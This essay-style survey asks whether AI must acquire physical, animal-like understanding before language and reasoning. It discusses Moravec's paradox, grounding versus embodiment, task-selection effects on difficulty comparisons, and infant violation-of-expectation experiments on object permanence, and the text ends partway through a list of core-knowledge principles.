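There are good reasons to be careful when comparing language models with people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from as much text as a person could read in about 20,000 years. A child could not acquire the same knowledge that way during childhood. *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, includes a warning from the cognitive scientist Sean Trott that a psychological test may measure one thing in a person and another in a model. Animals, unlike language models, share an evolutionary history with people, which gives researchers some grounds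 for comparing them.

People born blind know a good deal about what things look like, and much of this must come from language. A language model gets such knowledge from patterns in text, but *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* presents evidence that blind people also work it out from what objects are for. For example, they might reason that a fairytale book probably has many colours because colours help it please a child, whereas an instruction manual doesn't need them. If people learn about appearance this way, they are using language together with an understanding of causes, which may or may not have come from language too.

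Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data, using non-verbal versions of the same tasks. They expect the networks trained without language to acquire animal-like intelligence, possibly better than a language model would, but to struggle with analogy, a sophisticated understanding of other minds and learning skills unrelated to survival. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video to control a robot arm, fits the first half of this prediction. The second half matters more, because a video-trained system that became good at analogies without language would be strong evidence against their view.

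### The order in which abilities arrived

The position also implies that an AI system that learns from enough text should become competent at a wide range of intellectual work early and at bodily skills late. People write at length about law, medicine, feelings and mathematics, but they seldom describe how hard to grip an egg, because the reader already knows.

AI has developed in roughly this order, though many experts expected otherwise. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake and colleagues wrote that machines lagged "strikingly" in their use of language. They proposed starting with other ingredients of human thought, including intuitive physics, and expected progress in understanding language to come alongside progress on these. Within about seven years, language models were passing professional exams while robots still had trouble with laundry. LeCun complains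 that the models are helpless in the physical world, but someone who held Lupyan's view would have expected that.

Other explanations predict the same order. Moravec's evolutionary argument implies that movement will come late. Differences in the supply of data could also produce this order, since the internet contains vast amounts of text and very few recordings of the forces in a robot's fingers. Companies have also spent far more on language models than on the alternatives. The order is evidence against the claim that animal abilities must come first, but it doesn't show that language has special powers.

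Xu and colleagues ran a more specific test of the models' knowledge of individual words. They compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings covered qualities such as how exciting a word is, and others covered how much people experience the thing through a particular sense or through actions with a particular part of the body. They checked whether each model's ratings were as close to a person's as one person's were to another's.

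| Type of question | Comparisons in which the model was as close as another person |
|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and other non-bodily qualities | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, had all six successes on the senses and movement. The models with visual training also agreed better with people on visual qualities, although Gemini, which had such training, had no successes in the last two rows. In a second analysis, of how the models grouped words by similarity, OpenAI's models did worst on movement, while Google's did about equally badly on movement and the senses. These are old models, and rating how much people use their hands with a flower is very different from picking one. Still, the results fit the idea that text conveys abstract qualities well and bodily ones poorly.

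### Whether a learner can unpack what language compresses

The philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun draw a different lesson from that weakness. They argue in their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language* that language compresses knowledge so heavily that a reader needs prior experience to recover it. A musical score leaves out most of what a listener hears and all of the skill needed to play the piece. A reader of "the box was in the pen" can tell that "pen" means a playpen only by knowing how big boxes and pens are. They also cite reading research suggesting that how well a child understands a passage depends mainly on how much the child already knows about its subject. They conclude that a system trained on language alone would have only a shallow understanding, however much text it read.

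If this is right, Lupyan and colleagues have misread their own evidence. Number words help children because children already have a sense of quantity and objects to count. A machine without either might learn from the same words only how to talk about numbers.

They answer that a large enough body of text contains much of the missing background. In learning to predict words, models have picked up relations between colours and between causes and effects that many researchers thought nobody could learn from text. In his 2023 interview, Lupyan also questioned how much grounding a learner needs, since it would be strange if words meant nothing to a system without any experience and had their full meaning after a little. He added that much of what people say is abstract, and that the meaning of an abstract word lies largely in its relations to other words. He described informal exercises in which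 he and others deleted words from a passage. Deleting the most concrete words removed some detail, but deleting the most abstract ones made the passage incomprehensible.

Critics often add that models succeed only because embodied people wrote the text. Lupyan replies that children also learn from the speech of embodied people. This answers the claim that each learner must personally experience everything it talks about, but it doesn't show that a learner can do without any experience, because children have bodies too. Lupyan finds it plausible that models learn "backwards", with language first and grounding later.

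The objection holds up better as a claim about bodily knowledge than as a claim about understanding in general. Browning and LeCun wrote that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that it could attend to only about a paragraph at a time. Neither is true of today's models, and it would be odd to call the understanding behind their new mathematical proofs shallow in the same sense. But Xu and colleagues' results support the argument about bodily knowledge, as does Anna Ivanova's finding, in the symposium on language and machine intelligence, that language models have consistent gaps in their physical and spatial knowledge. Lupyan himself said in 2023 that the models were not yet doing things in the world as animals do.

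Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and one of Lake's co-authors in 2016, thinks the weakness goes beyond bodily knowledge. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he calls language "the human superpower" but argues that it extends a capacity for modelling the world that even mice have. As evidence he cites the uneven abilities of language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered every question correctly on the AIME, a very hard American school maths contest, in December 2025, but scored less than 75 per cent on a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds. People who can solve the AIME problems can nearly always solve the children's problems, so the model's skill must be organised differently from theirs. This doesn't show that missing experience is the cause, and newer models may have closed this gap.

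Tenenbaum would keep language models but have them do less. In a design that he and his colleagues have tested on a small scale, a language model translates what someone says into a short program describing the possible situations and how likely each one is. A separate system then reasons by running the program. If a friend mentions that the strongest player on a team has been injured, the language model would update the program, and the second system would work out the team's new chances of winning. The language model could be much smaller than today's, since it would only have to understand what people say. The design depends on whether engineers can supply the knowledge that a child has before learning to speak, whereas Lupyan and colleagues expect a sufficiently powerful learner to recover much of it from language.

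## The case that physical skill need not come first

Someone can accept that cats understand objects and that language models handle them badly, and still deny that this shows how far AI is from general intelligence. This view claims less than Lupyan's because it doesn't depend on language having any special power. It requires only that a machine can reason well without a body and needn't learn things in the order humans do.

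### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan give a detailed version of this argument in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026). (Shrikanth Narayanan, of the University of Southern California, is not the Narayanan who fact-checked Moravec's paradox.) They start from five established definitions of intelligence, such as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and argue that anything with the following four properties would satisfy all five.

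- **Motivation:** it prefers some states of its environment to others and acts to reach them.
- **Prediction:** it can anticipate what comes next.
- **Understanding of causality:** it knows which changes its own actions bring about.
- **Learning from experience:** it uses past results to do better.

They leave out emotion, consciousness and the ability to invent new goals, which they regard as specific to human intelligence. A program that has no feelings and only follows instructions could therefore be intelligent.

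Ma and Narayanan think that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistical patterns. The other three properties do need it. To a system that only predicts symbols, "profit" and "loss" are just words that appear in different contexts, and something outside the text has to make one better than the other. Causality requires a system to act and observe the result. A program that has only read about switches knows that "switch" often appears near "light", but one that can change a setting and watch what happens can find out what causes what. To learn from experience, a system must be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones and bring about more of the good ones.

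They argue that none of this requires a body, because a digital environment with consistent rules also has consequences, such as the error message an agent gets when its code fails. They also answer the argument that every known intelligent agent has a body. In their view, survival is simply a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could demand as much intelligence.

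Their example is a language model that operates on the internet. It stores memories in files, writes its own tools and has a human helper who carries out its requests but contributes no ideas. Someone tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It offers to fix code or process data, works out which service pays best, and expands that one. The helper transfers the money and gets past the checks that websites use to keep out bots.

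If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a system without a body can have them all, then intelligence doesn't require a body. But Ma and Narayanan's evidence shows the properties in separate systems. A Go program learns from experience but can only play Go, while a language model predicts text about almost everything. The internet agent combines all four only because Ma and Narayanan assume that someone has implemented it "optimally", which assumes what they need to show.

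Their argument that grounding is necessary also has a gap. They note that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, and infer that intelligence must include something that needs grounding. That follows only if nothing outside their list of four could supply what prediction lacks.

### Physical intuition

In reply to Moravec's paradox, Ma and Narayanan argue that physical intuition isn't necessary for intelligence, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, and an agent that exists only on the internet never has to grip an egg. They also argue that a machine could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body, since neural networks have already learned about gravity from images alone.

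The argument about mastery depends on changing the standard for intelligence. Achieving goals "in a wide range of environments" is much more demanding than mastering one's own environment, a standard by which an unbeatable Go program would be intelligent. The internet agent meets the more demanding standard only if the internet is varied enough to count as a wide range of environments. It may well be, since people use it for law, science and trade, but then the agent counts as intelligent because its tasks are varied, and its lack of a body is irrelevant.

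Ma and Narayanan concede that learning physics from images is extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to do it. They even expect AI to arise first from embodied systems, because a consistent and sufficiently complex digital world is so hard to build. Their paper therefore argues that intelligence is possible without a body, but it doesn't support the claim that starting with language is quicker.

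They also consider the objection that digital signals carry too little information to stand in for the physical world. Part of their answer is the sampling theorem from signal processing. If the highest frequency in a signal is f, measurements taken at a rate above 2f are enough to reconstruct it exactly. Human hearing stops at about 20,000 cycles a second, so slightly more than 40,000 measurements a second can capture everything a person could hear. But the theorem only helps with signals that somebody has recorded. Recordings of touch are scarce, so a machine may lack the data even though nothing in principle prevents it from using them.

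### Different routes to the same ability

Children learn about objects before they learn algebra, which is a large part of the case for building machines in the same order. The main reason to doubt that inference is *multiple realizability*, the philosophical idea that different physical systems can produce the same mental state or ability. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) traces the idea to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s and illustrates it with chess. People can play with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, because a pawn is defined by where it starts and how it may move, regardless of what it is made of.

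In this form the idea is about what a mind is made of, whereas the argument about children is about how a mind develops. The idea therefore needs extending to say that the same ability can be acquired in different ways. In Go, for example, DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none, and both became stronger than any human player. Learning from human games thus wasn't necessary to reach that level. AlphaZero was the stronger of the two, however, so the example also shows that some routes are better than others.

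The argument from child development has the following steps.

1. Children acquire a simple physical ability, A, before an abstract ability, B.
2. In children, B depends on A.
3. Therefore a machine needs A before it can have B.

Piaget found, for example, that young children think a row of coins contains more coins after someone spreads it out. They later realise that the number stays the same, and Luo and colleagues describe this realisation as a foundation for later arithmetic. But step 3 follows only if every system that has B must develop it the way a child does, and a pocket calculator adds correctly without going through this stage.

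A calculator is a narrow device, and Luo and colleagues are concerned with reasoning that holds up when a problem changes. They accept that their argument may fail if this kind of reasoning is multiply realizable, but respond that children and neural networks may learn in similar ways. Piaget thought that children develop by fitting new experiences into their existing ideas and revising those ideas when the fit fails. This is a general method of learning from data, as is training a neural network. If the two are similar enough, the order of learning might matter for both. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a network on the same data, one with simple physical scenes first and the other with everything mixed together.

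Multiple realizability can't show that a machine has found another route to robust reasoning, and it doesn't make human development irrelevant to AI. McGrath and Russin point out that someone watching chess without knowing the rules can see that the pieces in the front row look alike, which suggests that they move alike. In the same way, studies of children can suggest what a language model might be missing, even if they can't prove that the model needs it.

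### Animals and ghosts

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applies a similar idea to language models in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to Sutton's remark about the squirrel. He writes that AI companies are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By ghosts he means imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents.

Like Zador, Karpathy thinks animals owe much of their ability to evolution. His example is a newborn zebra, which is soon running after its mother. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they have an enormous amount of text. He therefore calls training on that text "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a starting point from which it can learn by trial and error.

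In his interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of learning, whereas training on text gives a model knowledge. Karpathy replied that training gives a model both, because the model memorises facts but also picks up general methods for completing patterns, which let it adapt to new examples in a conversation. He would like to remove much of the memorised knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too much on their memories.

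Karpathy also described a failed project at OpenAI, in which he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Developers have since succeeded by building such agents on top of language models, and Karpathy concludes that "you have to get the language model first". But web pages consist largely of text, so the result may not carry over to physical tasks such as handling a wet glass.

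In *The space of minds*, Karpathy writes that animals are under more pressure to be "general" than language models, which he calls ghosts, because failing at any task can kill an animal. A language model faces no comparable penalty for miscounting the letters in a word, so its abilities can remain uneven. He thinks further training might make ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay as different as planes and birds. If he is right, a language model's weaknesses don't place it below a cat on a single scale, but they make it risky to infer from its success at one task that it will succeed at another.

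### What "general" means

Some of the disagreement about physical skill is about the word "general". LeCun said on a podcast in 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", arguing that people use the term for human intelligence, which is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

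LeCun sets out his case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), written with three co-authors. The paper argues that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. It also reports the objection from Hassabis and Elon Musk that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis regards the brain as general in the sense that a Turing machine is, meaning it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

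Hassabis and LeCun can both be right, as a small calculation shows. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, rules that assign a further yes or no to each set. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, so someone who has seen half the cases can only guess at the rest. But a person with pencil and paper could write down the answers to all 1,024 cases and look them up. People can therefore master any such rule eventually, as Hassabis says, but they can learn only a tiny fraction of them quickly, as LeCun says.

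This part of the dispute is about what "general" means. A machine doesn't need hands if "general" means able to solve every problem that a person could solve on paper, but it does if the word means able to do everything that people do for a living. We can choose either meaning without learning anything about what machines can do. The factual questions are how quickly people and machines learn tasks unlike any they have seen before, and whether learning about the physical world helps with tasks that aren't physical.

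LeCun's position also makes his comparison with cats harder to interpret. If human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities, there is no single scale on which a cat stands between today's machines and a person. A machine could be better than people at mathematics and worse than a cat at jumping onto a shelf, and we couldn't infer from either result how far it had to go overall. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of general intelligence with that of a system that can learn to "exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and also do useful things that people can't. Housework and building work are surely important, so a system that could never learn them would fall short, but this goal doesn't specify which abilities have to come first.

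### What would count against the position

Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, which risks excluding physical failure from the start. Under that definition, a robot's failure in a kitchen can't count against a system whose environment is the internet. Karpathy uses a stricter standard. He told Patel that people at OpenAI originally used "AGI" to mean a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he still uses that definition. He calls leaving out physical work "a pretty major concession", since he guesses that people could do only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy's work from home. If he is right, an AI that could do all of that work would still leave at least 80 per cent of the economy's work undone.

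The position is more than a definition only if it predicts how well systems will do at tasks that don't look physical. The mathematical proofs of 2026 offer it some support, as does the fact that people with severe physical disabilities can reason very well, although those people still have bodies and senses. There would be strong evidence against it if language models kept making mistakes at office work because they misunderstood objects or space, and if training on video or robot data corrected those mistakes when the same amount of extra text did not. Without the comparison with extra text, an improvement might show only that more training helps.

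The claim that physical skill can come late needs a separate test with robots. Researchers could give two robots the same hands and the same amount of practice, but start one controller from a language model and the other from a network trained on video. If the robot that started from language did worse at first but caught up with practice, the order would affect how much training it needed but not its final ability. If it stayed behind however much it practised, and the same happened with other robots and tasks, that would be good evidence that physical understanding has to come first.

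## Whether the age of a skill in evolution predicts its difficulty for machines

An experiment with two robots would directly test whether physical understanding has to come before language. Most people who expect physical skills to stay hard for machines argue from evolution instead, as Moravec did.

### Moravec's explanation

Arvind Narayanan quotes the key passage of *Mind Children* in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows.

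1. Animals have perceived and moved for a very long time. Moravec writes of "a billion years of experience" encoded in the sensory and motor parts of the human brain.
2. Natural selection kept the improvements, so people are now superb at these skills and hardly notice using them.
3. Abstract thought is "perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Selection has had little time to improve it, so people do it badly and with effort.
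4. An engineer who wants a machine to see as well as a person must therefore match an excellent design. To match a person's reasoning, she only has to equal a poor one.

Arithmetic is the clearest case of a skill for which the human brain is poorly designed. Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* describes how William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

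Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots because of the same evolutionary timetable. He also expected, based on it, that language and reasoning would be fairly simple to add to a machine that could already act in the world.

Moravec did not think that old skills would stay out of reach. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article from 1999, blamed a shortage of computing power and estimated its size from the retina. The retina checks about a million small regions of the image for edges and movement, ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each check:

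1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so Moravec estimated its processing power at roughly 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected computers to reach that speed in 30 or 40 years, and robots to have human intellectual abilities by 2040.

He also said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some skill once their computers matched the whole brain. Computers have now reached that point by Erdil's estimate, which puts the brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Such chips have been available for years and robots still can't run a household, so raw computing power can't have been the only obstacle. Robots may simply lack training data or a better way of learning.

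### From age to difficulty

Natural selection may have worked on vision for hundreds of millions of years because good vision is hard to design, or it may have started early because seeing was useful early. Erdil therefore adds two conditions to Moravec's rule. Getting better at the skill must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction, and there must have been room for improvement, since a skill that reached its best design quickly would not have improved in the millions of years that followed.

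Communication is his example of an old skill that selection did little to improve. An animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly. Computers now exchange data far faster than people can talk.

These conditions make the rule more plausible but harder to test, because nobody can observe how strongly past selection acted on a skill. Erdil suggests looking instead at how much people differ in the skill. Selection should have made everyone similarly good at the skills that mattered most, so if outstanding performers are far better than typical ones with the same training, machines should learn that skill early.

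One reader of his essay objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another replied that a person can walk a marathon in about nine hours, only four and a half times the fastest runner's time, but a random person given four and a half times as long to think would still lose to the best chess players. The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't establish which skill varies more, because finishing times and chess results are on different scales.

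Moravec's inference that a recent skill should be easy to build is weaker. Science may have appeared late because it depends on many older abilities. Moravec wrote that reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by" older sensorimotor knowledge. If so, an engineer has to supply that knowledge too, and the 100,000 years cover only the last stage of the skill's evolution.

Moravec's evidence that reasoning is easy for machines came from programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. These programs succeeded in closed domains, and Narayanan thinks such successes seldom carry over to problems that require common sense. People who cite the paradox usually count common sense as hard for machines, so they can't also say that reasoning in general is easy.

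Evolution also works very differently from training a network. It depends on random changes in living things, and even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take bacteria hundreds of generations to spread. An engineer can start from millions of recorded examples and adjust every parameter after each batch, so the time a skill took to evolve is a poor guide to how long it will take to train.

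Erdil develops this point from the mismatch Zador noticed between the small genome and the enormous number of synapses. Zador concludes that animals are born with most of their abilities, whereas Erdil concludes that evolution produced the brain's layout and learning method, and that each person learns most of the rest. If Erdil is right, engineers lack a learning method as good as the brain's for the old skills, but they can partly make up for that with more data. They have plenty of text and photographs, but far less data on touch and movement.

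### Images before conversation

The order in which machines acquired their skills does not fit the rule that older skills are harder for them. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, ten years before the release of ChatGPT. Under the rule, machines should have mastered language first, because it evolved much more recently than object recognition.

Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. Narayanan attributes the delay to hardware, since the method needed graphics processors, which researchers only began using for AI at about the time of the breakthrough. This fits Moravec's account of computing power quite well, but it fits badly with how others use his paradox, because nobody could have told from the age of the skill that the problem was about to become much easier. A defender of the rule can say that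 vision as a whole is still unsolved, and labelling the objects in a photograph is admittedly a much narrower skill than seeing as a cat does. But researchers used to cite computer vision, including this task, as an illustration of the paradox.

Erdil argues that language is new in evolutionary terms, so it is no surprise that chatbots arrived before household robots. But Moravec never counted conversation among the tasks that are easy for machines. He had in mind checkers, chess, theorem proving and formal tests, and in *The Universal Robot* he limited his claim about thinking machines to "very narrow areas of rational thought".

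In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay for Edge, Moravec described the chess computer Deep Blue and the early theorem provers as isolated successes. His 1997 passage *The Great Flood* pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands and chess in the foothills. "Social interaction", of which conversation is a large part, was on the peaks beside locomotion and hand-eye coordination. Language models have climbed one of these peaks, while robots still struggle with the others. Explaining this difference by how recently language evolved means adjusting the rule after the result is known.

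### How the choice of tasks can create the paradox

Narayanan suspects that the paradox reflects what interests AI researchers more than it reflects the tasks themselves. Sorting tasks into four groups, using his examples, makes his argument easier to follow.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Noughts and crosses; measuring how bright an image is | Playing football |
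| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs or share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both people and machines without remarking on it. Serious researchers mostly avoid problems that are hard for both, because they expect no progress. These include thousands of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, which they have strong mathematical reasons to think will always be hard for computers. Problems that are easy for only one of the two attract attention. Playing football is hard for machines, but researchers know it is possible because people do it. Searching the web is hard for people, so a machine that does it saves them a great deal of work.

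A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each cell contains 100 tasks. Knowing that a task is hard for people then reveals nothing about whether it is hard for machines, and the correlation between the two is zero. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they always agree, and −1 that they are always opposite.) Now suppose that researchers discuss all the tasks in the top right and bottom left but only ten in each of the other cells. The correlation among the tasks they discuss is

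(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) ≈ −0.82.

They would see a strong inverse relation that doesn't exist in the full set.

Some benchmarks select tasks in this way on purpose. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) is a set of reasoning puzzles intended to challenge the leading AI systems of its time. It includes only puzzles that people can solve, chosen from a larger pool tested on people. This is a reasonable way to find out what machines lack, but failures on such a test can't show that whatever people find easy is hard for machines.

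The calculation proves that selection could produce the paradox, but not that it did. Narayanan's proposed test doesn't settle the question either, because there is no complete list of tasks to sample from, and anyone can change the result by adding thousands of trivial sums or impossible predictions. A fair test needs a limited set of tasks chosen for a reason unrelated to the result, such as everything people do in paid work.

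Before the paradox had a name, Newell, one of the founders of AI, suspected that it grew out of researchers' interests. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), he called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and that the functions people share with animals were very difficult. He traced the idea to a split between 1955 and 1965, when researchers working on problem-solving thought the tasks studied by those working on pattern recognition were intellectually trivial. By 1971 the main AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

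Newell belonged to the problem-solving camp, and in this passage he explains where the belief came from but offers no evidence against it. Elsewhere in the chapter he accepts much of the observation behind it, writing that early programs could play chess and solve IQ-test analogies but could not do the supposedly trivial things people call common sense.

### Measuring difficulty for people and machines

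Since Narayanan published his essay in January 2026, two groups have compared how difficult limited sets of tasks are for people and for AI. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) used 100 puzzles, 20 of each of five types. It measured difficulty for people by how long they took to answer correctly, and difficulty for three AI models by how much text the models generated while reasoning.

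Among puzzles of the same type, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, mainly because the arithmetic puzzles were hardest for people but easiest for every model. Mazes were hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

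Finding a route is an old skill and arithmetic is a new one, so Moravec would have predicted this part of the result. But Minesweeper, which no animal evolved to play, was also easier than average for people and harder than average for two of the models. A difficulty with spatial layouts would explain both results without reference to age. The inverse relation also depends on only five types of puzzle and might disappear with a different five. Wang and colleagues caution that time and text are different measures, and they chose puzzles that people and models could both solve reliably.

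In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, the agents did badly on 76.3 per cent of the tasks that people had judged hard, 57.4 per cent of those judged medium and 44.4 per cent of those judged easy. The tasks people judged harder were therefore also harder for the agents, contrary to Pinker's slogan that the hard problems are easy. Still, the agents failed at many of the easy tasks, which the researchers attribute to the demands those tasks make on perception and interaction. That exception is consistent with Moravec's argument. The human ratings are predictions of difficulty and may be wrong.

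*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of all paid work. Schaal had three AI models score about 19,000 job tasks on four features, including Erdil's measure of how much people differ. Management, science and engineering ranked as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest.

Schaal considers this consistent with Moravec's paradox. But the models scored written descriptions of the tasks by the theory's own criteria, and nobody measured how well a machine could do the work. So the index shows what the theory predicts but can't confirm the theory. Some scores are also doubtful. Pharmacy technicians rank among the most exposed workers, apparently because one of the three models gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title.

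### Alarm, false comfort and the limits of reasoning

Narayanan thinks belief in the paradox does harm in two ways. If people regard reasoning as easy for machines, they expect AI to be superhuman soon at science or at running a company, and some would fund AI science at the expense of human scientists. The belief also leads people to assume that manual workers have plenty of time before robots can do their jobs, because they regard robotics as hard. He calls this false comfort, because a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in vision.

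He would rather society prepared for technologies that already exist, since even a breakthrough takes a long time to spread. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam with electric power. His advice is useful to governments, but how quickly people adopt machines has no bearing on how close those machines are to general intelligence.

His own claims about reasoning have held up unevenly. He wrote in January that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth", and that AI was still far from replacing experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. By September, Wang and colleagues judged that the latest systems were comparable to highly skilled human researchers, based on recent breakthroughs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. That makes "myth" look too strong, at least for mathematics, although matching skilled researchers isn't superhuman.

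One of his explanations has held up better. He suggested that AI reasons well where it can make millions of attempts and learn quickly and accurately which ones succeeded. Lean can check mathematical proofs this way, but nothing comparable exists for legal arguments. He added that in medicine, a machine is also limited by what people have discovered so far.

The breakthroughs in mathematics are harder to reconcile with his suspicion that abstract reasoning can't be learned separately from the abilities of animals. The models may have learned enough of those abilities from text, or mathematics may depend on them less than law does.

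His explanation about checking doesn't rely on biology, and its predictions differ from those based on a skill's evolutionary age. A camera can show immediately whether a robot has folded a towel, so by his explanation towel-folding should be easier to learn than legal argument, even though each attempt takes a robot longer than a program takes to check a proof.

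## What infants understand about objects, and how it is known

The argument for building animal-level abilities first begins with the premise that animals and infants understand objects without language. It doesn't depend on when those abilities evolved. Psychologists have had to find ways to test the premise without asking questions, because a five-month-old can't answer them.

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists relied on Piaget's observations of how infants search to judge what they understand about objects. If someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, an infant younger than about nine months doesn't try to lift the cloth, even though she can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that a toy out of sight no longer exists for her. But to get the toy she has to lift the cloth first, and Piaget himself found that infants only start combining actions in this way at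 about nine months. Younger infants might know where the toy is but be unable to organise a search, so psychologists needed a test that didn't involve reaching.

### The rotating screen

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) devised a test that relies on infants getting bored. Twenty-one infants, averaging five and a half months old, each sat on a parent's lap and watched a small stage. A wooden screen, hinged to the floor, swung back and forth like a drawbridge.

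1. **Habituation.** With nothing behind it, the screen swung through 180 degrees, from lying flat towards the infant to lying flat away from her, and back again. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The experimenters repeated the trials until she was looking for no more than half as long as at the start, which took about seven trials.
2. **The box.** The experimenters placed a yellow box with red stars behind the screen, in its path, and let the infant see it.
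3. **The possible event.** The screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and swung back.
4. **The impossible event.** The screen rose, hid the box and carried on through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. When it swung back, the box was standing there intact.

The experimenters produced the impossible event with a one-way mirror. Changing the lights switched the infant's view to an identical stage with no box on it. They made the same switch during habituation so the slight flicker would not be new. The observers who timed the infants' looking could not see the stage, and the parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

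Before the test, the infants had seen the full swing many times, but the shorter swing was new. An infant who thought the hidden box no longer existed should look longer at the shorter swing. An infant who remembered the box and expected it to block the screen should look longer at the full swing. The infants looked longer at the full swing in all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first. If they had no preference, a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000.

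To test whether infants just enjoy large movements, Baillargeon and colleagues showed another 22 infants the same two swings with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. This group had no overall preference. Infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials, but not after that.

Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds have object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight, and that they also expect solid objects not to pass through each other. The screen's full swing would surprise them only if they thought the box was still there and should stop the screen. Inferring knowledge from greater surprise at an impossible event than at a matched possible one became known as the violation-of-expectation method.

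### From permanence to collisions

Two years later, *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) reported the same result in four-and-a-half-month-olds, and in those three-and-a-half-month-olds who had habituated quickly. Other researchers applied the method to more kinds of events. The table lists some of the main findings, as described in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a review that defends the method.

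| Year | Age in months | What surprised the infants | What they seem to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 5½ | A screen swings through the space occupied by a hidden box | Permanence and solidity |
| 1987 | 5½ | A tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen with a high window and doesn't appear in the window | Hidden objects keep their height |
| 1992 | 2½ | An object seems to roll through an obstacle | Solidity |
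| 1993 | 4½ | A hand lets go of a box in mid-air and the box stays there | Objects fall without support |
| 1994 | 11 | A small rolling cylinder knocks a toy farther than a medium-sized one did | Larger objects push harder |

Infants also miss changes that seem obvious to adults. Before about seven and a half months, they don't react if a dotted ball rolls behind a narrow screen and a striped one comes out. Before eleven and a half months, they don't react if a green ball turns red. They seem to keep track of whether an object is there well before they keep track of what it looks like.

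Handling the objects first helps infants notice these changes. After holding both balls, infants of ten and a half months noticed the change of colour, and infants of six and a half months noticed the change of pattern. This is some of the most direct evidence that physical experience improves an infant's knowledge of objects. But infants of two and a half months, who can barely grasp anything, already react when one object seems to pass through another, so their expectation that objects are solid can't come from skilled handling.

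### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on the rotating-screen experiment, explains the early findings by proposing that infants have core knowledge, which she thinks may be innate. The part of this knowledge that deals with objects follows three main principles.

- **Cohesion:** an object moves as one connected whole and doesn't break up or merge with its neighbours.
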